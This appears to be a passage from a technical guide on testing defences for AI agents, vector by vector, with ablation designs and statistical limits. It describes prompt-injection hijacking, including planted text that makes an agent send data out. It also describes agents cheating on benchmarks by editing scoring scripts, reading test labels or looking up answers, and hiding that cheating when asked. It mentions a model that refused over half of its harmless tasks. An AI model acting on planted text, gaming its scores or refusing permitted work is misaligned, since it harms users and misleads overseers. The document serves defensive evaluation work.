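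For a defence as restrictive as CaMeL, the decision depends on how much harm a compromise would do. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, and with it none did. If CaMeL also makes the agent fail 13.4% more of its tasks, it is worthwhile only if a compromise costs about 9,000 times as much as a failed task:

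0.134 / (0.001 × 0.015) ≈ 8,900

The two rates come from different benchmarks. In the one with attacks, Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, which may have kept its attack rate low. If better attacks raised the rate from 1.5% to 15%, a compromise would need to do only about 900 times as much harm as a failed task. That much harm is easy to imagine with a bank transfer or medical records, but less so with a restaurant recommendation.

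A company can also redesign only part of a system. A plan fixed in advance would make the coding agent's work difficult, because the agent has to read error messages and decide what to try next. But the agent could still work normally on its training code if the scoring script and test labels were kept on another machine. A separate reader with no other access could handle outside web pages.

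## How to test a mitigation vector by vector

If the company moves the scoring script and test labels to another machine, it should check whether this stops the cheating it was meant to stop, whether it makes another attack easier, and whether the agent can still do its job. A single success rate for all attacks combined would hide most of this, so the company has to test each vector separately, with and without the defence.

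### Listing the vectors

Testing starts with a list of what needs protecting and the channels through which that protection could fail. Part of the coding agent's list might look like this.

| What could fail | Channel | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| The score is honest | Scoring code | The agent edits the scoring script |
| The score is honest | Files | The training code reads the test messages |
| The score is honest | Tool results | The agent finds a public copy of the test answers |
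| Customer data stays private | Messages between agents | The agent forwards details that the data-cleaning agent doesn't need |
| Customer data stays private | Outgoing links | Planted text in a web page makes the agent send data out |
| The agent follows only its user | Memory | A note from an earlier session contains an outsider's instruction |

Each row has to be specific enough for someone to write an attack from it. "Prompt injection" is too broad, since a filter may stop it in web pages but miss it in stored notes. For the rows about scoring, Wang and colleagues offer a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers to answer before release. They also warn that individually harmless flaws can combine into an exploit, so some rows should describe chains of flaws.

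The list should also record how much harm each vector could do. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the testers tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to email the user's largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. The average did not show that running a malicious script was both very damaging and often successful.

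### Showing that each vector is open

Next, the company runs a scripted attack on each vector with every defence switched off. The script is a prepared web page or note for planted text, and a fixed program that makes the forbidden edit or opens the forbidden file for cheating by the agent itself. The attack can use dummy customer records and a harmless marker word to avoid risking real data.

An attack that fails without the defence can't show that the defence works. The attack may be badly written, or something else may be stopping it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing at least one setup without the cloud provider's filter where possible, because that filter can make a vector look closed when the company's own system has left it open. If every attack on a vector fails without the defence, the results should list that vector as "not shown to be open", which is a weaker claim than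 "safe".

The company then tests every defence against every vector, including vectors the defence wasn't designed to stop. Atinafu and Cohen did this for two defences and two vectors, using four regimes. Hossain and colleagues switched off their six gates one at a time, but they did this only for direct attacks in the user's message, so they couldn't show whether the gate on tool results is needed against attacks in tool results.

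### Which combinations to run

Six defences that can each be on or off give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A shorter design uses 14 of them.

| Condition | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | How often the attack works to begin with |
| Each defence alone | 6 | What that defence stops by itself |
| All but one | 6 | What opens up if that defence fails |
| All together | 1 | The risk that remains |

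With six vectors and 120 attacks for each combination of vector and condition, the shorter design takes 10,080 runs, compared with 46,080 for testing every combination of defences. In general, it needs 2k + 2 conditions for k defences. With three defences, that is eight conditions, the same number as testing every combination, so it saves no runs.

Testing each defence alone can give the opposite impression from removing one defence at a time from the full system. If two filters catch exactly the same attacks, each looks valuable alone, but switching off either one in the full system changes nothing. A company that ran only the removal tests might decide that neither filter was needed and remove both. When an attacker has two open routes, a defence that closes only one may look useless when tested alone but matter in the full system, where the other route is also closed.

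For six defences, the shorter design skips every combination of two, three or four. Suppose three of the defences are filters, and the system blocks a message only if at least two of them flag it. One filter alone blocks nothing, and removing one from the full set makes no difference because the other two still flag the attack. Each filter therefore looks useless in both tests, although removing two would let every attack through.

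The design can also miss a clash between two defences. If A and B together create an opening that either C or D would close, none of the 14 conditions will reveal it, because every condition that includes both A and B also includes C or D. The company can add a few combinations for defences that share a component or a channel. It should always test the exact combination it plans to use.

### Controls that do honest work

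A defence can stop every attack by blocking every request. Hossain and colleagues tested a filter that came close to this by rejecting text to which a language model assigns a low probability. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5 with the filter on, but their tests with harmless requests showed that this result was misleading. They recommend reporting false alarms and how many harmless requests get through alongside the attack success rate.

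The benign controls must also include legitimate actions that the defence might wrongly flag. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, the control runs made no edits. None of them set off a false alarm, but an agent that rewrites the training code for legitimate reasons might. Zhong and colleagues' patched verifier accepted the reference solution but rejected every honest one, so a control that tested only the reference solution would have missed the failure.

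When a defence lowers an agent's score, some of the lost points may have come from cheating. According to NIST, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online and found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, reduced their performance by about 15%. The block removed access to the answers, but it could also have removed material the models were using properly. Only a review of the runs can show how much of the drop came from each.

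### Natural runs

To estimate how often an agent would cheat on its own, the company also has to give it ordinary tasks and watch what it does. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated least often in UK AISI's hacking tests, in 7.8% of runs. At that rate, a company would need 37 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Hamin and Edelman found a successful lookup of newer code in 0.1% of coding logs. For behaviour that rare, the company would need about 3,000 runs.

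Tasks that cannot be solved honestly make cheating easier to spot. NIST describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. These rates do not carry over to ordinary tasks, where the agent can succeed honestly, but the tests show which vectors an agent will try under pressure.

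Somebody has to go through the logs, because UK AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. CAISI used language models to help review the logs. It started with reviewer models that flagged too much, so that people could discard the false alarms and refine the rules. The reviewer models became more reliable when CAISI told them how each task was meant to be solved.

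### Attacks designed around the defence

A defence also has to be tested against people who know how it works and want to get past it. CAISI and UK AISI ran such a test on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after older attacks had become much less effective against it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% was not just the result of tuning an attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

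The results should also include how hard the attackers tried, since surviving an afternoon of attacks is weaker evidence of security than surviving a month of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A company that can't afford many attackers might therefore do best to reuse attacks developed against a robust model.

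After every patch, the attackers should search again from scratch, as Wang and colleagues did in their second audits. Repeating the old exploit would test only whether the patch blocks it.

The company should also repeat the tests when it changes the model, the cloud provider or the agent's tools. Hossain and colleagues checked whether eight findings from cloud models held on two models they ran locally, and only four did. On GPT-5, for instance, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 7% to 13% when the last of the six gates was switched off. Switching it off had no effect on the other two models. The increase on GPT-5 was from two successful attacks to four, so it may have been due to chance.

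Repeating every test after each small update may be impractical. A smaller check can cover all the vectors with every defence on, plus the undefended attacks that only the old model or provider had stopped, since these are the most likely to start working after the change.

### What to record

For each vector and condition, the company should separately count how many runs contained an attempt, how many attempts a defence blocked, and how many attempts succeeded. Some attempts will be neither blocked nor successful. For example, an agent may edit the scoring script but make a mistake that leaves the score unchanged. If the company can't tell from the logs whether a run contained an attempt, it should give that run its own label.

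The score stays accurate whether an attack is blocked or never attempted, but only a blocked attack is evidence that the mitigation works. Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs with a locked scoring script. One tries to edit the script in 40 runs, and the lock stops it every time. The other never tries, so its runs would look the same even if the lock were broken. Atinafu and Cohen's natural agents likewise didn't attempt leakage, so only the scripted attacks could test the defense against it.

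The company should also record what stopped each attack, as Hossain and colleagues did, and rerun the attack with that defence turned off to see whether anything else stops it.

Testers should measure lost work and added time on runs without an attack. On Qwen, Hossain and colleagues' gates made runs with a direct attack more than four times as fast, because a blocked run ends before the remaining models do any work. Someone who timed only those runs would think the gates speed up the system.

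### A worked example

The table below gives invented results for three defences of the coding agent. A lock protects the scoring script, an address list limits where the agent can send data, and a monitor uses a language model to stop suspicious actions. The middle columns show how many of 100 different attacks on each vector succeeded.

| Defences on | Script edited | Trained on test data | Planted text sends data out | Average | Honest tasks completed |
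|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 90 | 84 | 90 | 92% |
| Lock | 0 | 90 | 84 | 58 | 92% |
| Address list | 96 | 90 | 3 | 63 | 88% |
| Monitor | 21 | 12 | 87 | 40 | 80% |
| Lock and address list | 0 | 90 | 3 | 31 | 88% |
| Lock and monitor | 0 | 12 | 87 | 33 | 80% |
| Address list and monitor | 21 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 77% |
| All three | 0 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 77% |

The monitor has the best average of the three defences when each is used alone. But it would not help a company that is mainly worried about customer data, since 87 attacks on that vector succeeded with the monitor and 84 without it. The address list has the worst average but is the only defence that protects the data.

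Removing the lock while the other two mitigations stay in place raises the number of successful edits of the scoring script from none to 21. The average rises only from 5 to 12, so on its own it makes the lock seem hardly worth keeping. The lock doesn't prevent any honest work, so there is little reason to drop it.

Whether to keep the monitor is a harder decision. Without it, the agent would complete 88% of its honest tasks instead of 77%, but attacks using the test data would succeed 90% of the time instead of 12%. Moving the test labels to another machine might protect them while letting the agent complete more honest tasks than it does with the monitor. The company could add that as a fourth defence, and testing all four would take ten conditions in the shorter design.

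### How much a zero proves

The zeros in such a table are less certain than they look. After no successes in n independent attacks, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, the kind that Atinafu and Cohen report, is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

This gives an upper limit of 11% for 30 attacks and 3% for 120. The same limits apply to false alarms, so a defence that raises none in 30 benign runs could still interrupt one benign task in nine.

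A calculation for several vectors at once needs more care. Suppose that the company makes 120 independent attacks on each of six vectors and all 720 fail. For a single vector, an exact one-sided limit comes from asking how high the success rate p could be before 120 failures in a row became less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.5%

The Bonferroni correction is a common way to make six such limits hold at the same time. It replaces 0.05 with 0.05/6, which raises each limit to 3.9%. An attacker who uses only one vector would succeed less than 4% of the time, whichever vector it is. For an attacker who tries all six vectors, the limits add up to about 23%.

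That 23% is mathematically valid but far too pessimistic. It would require every vector to be at its limit, and the chance of 720 failures would then be less than one in a trillion. A better method treats the results together. If p₁ to p₆ are the six success rates, then

P(all 720 fail) = Π(1 − pᵢ)¹²⁰ ≤ e^(−120 Σpᵢ)

This probability falls below 5% once the six rates add up to more than about 2.5%, so the company can be 95% confident that their sum is no higher. The same limit applies to the chance that an attacker who tries each vector once succeeds at least once, because that chance cannot exceed the sum, whether or not the successes are statistically independent. The Bonferroni limits remain useful when some vectors had successes and each vector needs its own estimate.

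Sending all 720 attacks to one vector, instead of spreading them over six, would lower the limit there to 0.4% but leave the other five untested.

Even a 2.5% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. With 25 independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed 47% of the time. When CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, so repeated attempts must help much more with some tasks than with others.

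### Why repeated runs add little

All these limits assume that the attacks are independent. Atinafu and Cohen's 120 scripted runs were not, since they consisted of 40 repeats on each of three tasks. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If repeats of a task always end the same way, ρ is 1 and the 120 runs count as only three. The Wilson limit for no successes is then 56% instead of 3%. If ρ is 0.1, the runs count as about 24 and the limit is 14%. When every run fails, the company can't estimate ρ from the results, so it can't use them to show that its repeats were independent.

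NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates an AI system's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider range of questions they represent. Estimates for the wider range are less certain, because a different selection of questions might have given a different result. NIST also splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency in answers to the same question. Repeating an attack reduces only the uncertainty from inconsistency, so a company limited to 120 runs should usually write more attacks and repeat each one less often.

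### Paired tests

To find out whether a defence makes a difference, the company should run the same attacks and tasks with it on and off. Hossain and colleagues did this with 30 questions per attack. On GPT-5, direct attacks succeeded on ten questions without the gates and five with them.

| | Attack fails with gates | Attack succeeds with gates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without gates | 6 | 4 |
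| Attack fails without gates | 19 | 1 |

The 23 questions with the same result both times cannot show which system is better. An exact McNemar test looks only at the other seven. If the gates had no effect, each of those seven would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of six to one or worse, in either direction, would then occur with probability

p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125

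This is well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On Qwen, the split was 23 to zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

A test like this reaches the significance threshold only if the defence changes the result on at least six questions, all in its favour. If one result changes the other way, eight must change in its favour. A defence therefore can't pass against an attack that rarely works without it. For example, the gate on tool results stopped both of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen, but with only two differences, p is 0.5.

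In the worked example, successful data thefts rose from 84 to 87 with the monitor, and the same test can show whether the monitor made data theft easier. Suppose five attacks worked only without the monitor and eight only with it. Then p is 0.58, so the increase is no reason to think the monitor made data theft easier.

A large table will also contain some false discoveries. Six vectors and 13 defended conditions allow 78 comparisons with the undefended system, and about four of them could have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The company should decide before the tests which comparisons matter most, and retest any surprising result with new attacks.

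### Current official guidance

CAISI's advice on hijacking covers much of the attack side of this procedure, including adaptive attacks, separate results for each malicious task and repeated attempts, but does not specify which combinations of defences to test. Its advice on cheating covers reviewing logs and closing loopholes. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance that covers only automated benchmarks of language models and agents. That month, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked for evidence on agent security that might inform technical guidelines for measuring it.

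UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* comes closer to a test of defences. It recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is sufficient, and that they use outside testers. However, it is about stopping users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model, so it does not address an agent that falsifies its own score.

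The principles allow developers to test their safeguards together or one at a time. In related work, UK AISI explains that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical. It describes how to test them separately and combine the results into an estimate of how much they slow down an attacker. Such an estimate could be too optimistic if the safeguards share a weakness. Developers could check it by running some attacks against the whole system.

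Guidance from NAAIMES (July 2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and evaluations of agents. It says many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers readers to other documents for the additional problems of evaluating them.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is most useful for listing the vectors to test. It covers rogue agents as well as attacks by outsiders, so a company that works through it is less likely to test only prompt injection. The company still has to turn each category into specific attacks on its own system.

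### Vectors that nobody listed

The table covers only the vectors that somebody thought of, however many runs it contains. A test of ChatGPT's ban on altering links could have tried thousands of altered addresses and found no leaks. The ZombieAgent attack used unaltered addresses, so the table would have needed a separate row for it.

To find vectors missing from its list, the company can tell some of its attackers what the system is supposed to protect without showing them the list. It can also roughly estimate how many vectors are missing by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 12 vectors, the other finds 10, and eight of these are the same, they have found 14 between them. Biologists estimate animal populations from similar overlaps, and their simplest formula gives a total of 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. If the teams had only four vectors in common, they would have found 18, but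 the estimated total would be 30.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every vector is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious vectors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams that search with the same language model may also miss the same vectors, and a nearly complete overlap would then make a poor list look finished.
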